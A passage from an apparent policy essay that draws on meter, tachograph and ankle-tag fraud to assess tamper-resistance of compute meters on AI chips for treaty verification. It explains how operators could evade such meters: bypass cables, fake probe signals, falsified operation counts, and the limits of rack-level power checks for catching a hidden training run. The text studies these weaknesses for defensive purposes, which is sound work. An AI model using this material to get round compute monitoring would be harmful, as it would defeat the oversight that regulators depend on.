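In a similar scandal in Malta, investigators were testing about 1,000 suspect electricity meters, according to The Malta Independent's *Government busts smart meter tampering racket* (2014). The rigged ones recorded less electricity than customers used. The energy minister put the country's electricity theft at 10% of consumption, or about €30 million a year. The suspect meters probably accounted for only part of this, since they would otherwise have had to hide an average of €30,000 each per year.

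The fraud again depended on insiders. Customers testified that they had paid €1,200 to €5,200 for a rigged meter, according to MaltaToday's *Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters*. The Malta Independent's *Man jailed two years for tampering with smart meters* (2014) reports that a former technician was jailed for two years after admitting he had tampered with about 250 meters. Proving who else was responsible was sometimes hard. A court overturned the conviction of one customer who had a rigged meter at home, according to MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta accounts chief acquitted of metre tampering as court overturns conviction*.

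### Comparing meters with the feeder

Electricity companies can check for tampering even when a rigged meter seems normal. They put a separate meter on the feeder, the cable that supplies a group of houses, and compare its reading with the total from the houses' own meters.

Suppose a feeder supplies 30 houses that each use 400 kWh a month, and the cables lose another 400 kWh. The feeder meter records 12,400 kWh. If two households have meters that record only a quarter of what they use, the house meters add up to 11,400 kWh. Of the 1,000 kWh gap, 400 kWh is cable losses and 600 kWh is theft. The same check would also detect electricity taken through a wire run around a meter.

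The gap doesn't show which house is responsible, and real figures are messy. Anderson, who helped design prepayment meters for South Africa, found that customers hoarded their electricity tokens and that meter readers lied about when they took readings. He thinks the gap can show investigators where to look, but not much more. Smart meters that all report at the same time should remove some of the timing errors.

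### False alarms and dishonest monitors

Britain uses electronic ankle tags to check that some offenders and suspects obey curfews. Serco and G4S, the companies responsible for the monitoring, dishonestly charged the government for tagging people who were in prison, abroad or dead.

The tags also raised false alarms. Several terrorism suspects were accused of tampering after their tags broke off. In one case, the court had Anderson and two colleagues wear tags. Anderson's broke when it caught on a radiator, and a colleague's broke after he wore it to play football. The operating company said that the plastic did not suffer from fatigue fractures, but the government would not reveal what the plastic was. Anderson's team tested a fragment and found that it was a type that does suffer from them. The court eventually freed the suspect.

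A broken seal on a chip meter could cause the same kind of dispute. Before a treaty counts broken seals as evidence of cheating, independent engineers should measure how often seals break in normal use, and accused operators should be able to see the results.

### Where the fraud entered

| Where | Example | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A box that imitates a truck's gearbox | Impossible journeys, physical searches | A second motion sensor in vehicles registered from 2012 |
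| Identity | Ghosting and borrowed driver cards | Comparison with tolls, cameras and delivery papers | A shared EU database, compulsory for member states since 2018 |
| Installer | Rigged electricity meters in Puerto Rico and Malta | Spot checks, internal investigation | In Malta, prosecutions and an amnesty for customers who confessed |
| Stored record | Missing driving-time records | Inspectors asked for them | Fines |
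| Maker's software | South African prepayment meters that gave maximum credit when the voltage dropped | Children in Soweto noticed and caused voltage drops on purpose | The maker removed and reprogrammed 100,000 meters, and almost went bankrupt |
| Monitoring company | Serco and G4S charging for tags nobody was wearing | Discovered years after the contracts began in 2005 | Lost contracts and fines totalling £63.6 million |

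The evidence only partly supports the idea that cryptography moved fraud from the stored record to the sensor and the people who service it. After encryption protected the tachograph's cable, attackers moved to the sensor at the end of it. But when records were still on paper, about a quarter of British driver convictions already involved the power or signal supply, and most of the others involved hiding or swapping charts. The Puerto Rican insiders changed the meters' settings, but not because cryptography had blocked an easier route. Security researchers told KrebsOnSecurity that some smart meters transmitted their security codes internally without encryption. No one has collected statistics comparing fraud on paper and digital tachographs, so the size of any shift is unknown.

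Most cheaters probably did not need to alter a finished record. They gave the recorder false information, used someone else's identity, paid a technician or withheld the record. The hash chains and signatures described earlier would do little against the first three methods, but they would make gaps left by withheld records easier to notice.

### Lessons for chip meters

Nobody can unscrew a counter built into a chip and put it in a simulator, as they can with a gearbox sensor. Electrical current probes and network taps lack this protection. An operator might run a second power cable around a probe or feed it an artificial signal. A verifier should therefore seal the cables as well as the probes, and combine instruments that an operator would have to fool in different ways.

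Maintenance would be a bigger problem for compute meters than it is for truck tachographs. Tachograph fitters need official approval, but some have still taken bribes. Data-centre technicians usually work for the operator or its contractors, and the largest clusters need repairs many times a day. The verifier should control any key that can reset or recalibrate a meter, and the log should have a separate code for each type of repair.

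Using one meter to enforce several rules could also lead more people to tamper with it. The speed limiter in European trucks uses the tachograph's signal, so drivers who only want to go faster have a reason to tamper with the tachograph. Anderson calls this a design error. If a chip's meter also enforced a paid licence or an export restriction, companies with no interest in hiding a training run would have a reason to tamper with it.

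The feeder check would transfer well to a rack of chips. Suppose a rack holds 72 chips and each chip's power reading has an independent error of 5%, so the error in their total is about 0.6%. If one busy chip falsely reported no power use, the total would fall about 1.4% short of the reading from a meter on the rack's supply, after allowing for fans and power-supply losses. On a meter for a building with 100,000 chips, one chip's missing power would be far too small to detect. The comparison would test only the power readings, so an operator could still pass it after falsifying the operation counts alone.

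Data centres are easier to inspect than trucks in some ways. They don't cross borders, and inspectors could keep cameras or even staff in the largest ones. A developer hiding a large training run would also have to falsify records from many chips, often for weeks, whereas a driver may need to falsify only one day's record.

But a flaw in one chip model could affect every chip in the building, much as the South African fault affected every meter of one make. A limit on training compute could also fail because of one hidden run, whereas tachographs can make roads safer even if some drivers cheat, because they deter many others. The detection rates that road inspectors accept would therefore be much too low for enforcing a compute limit.
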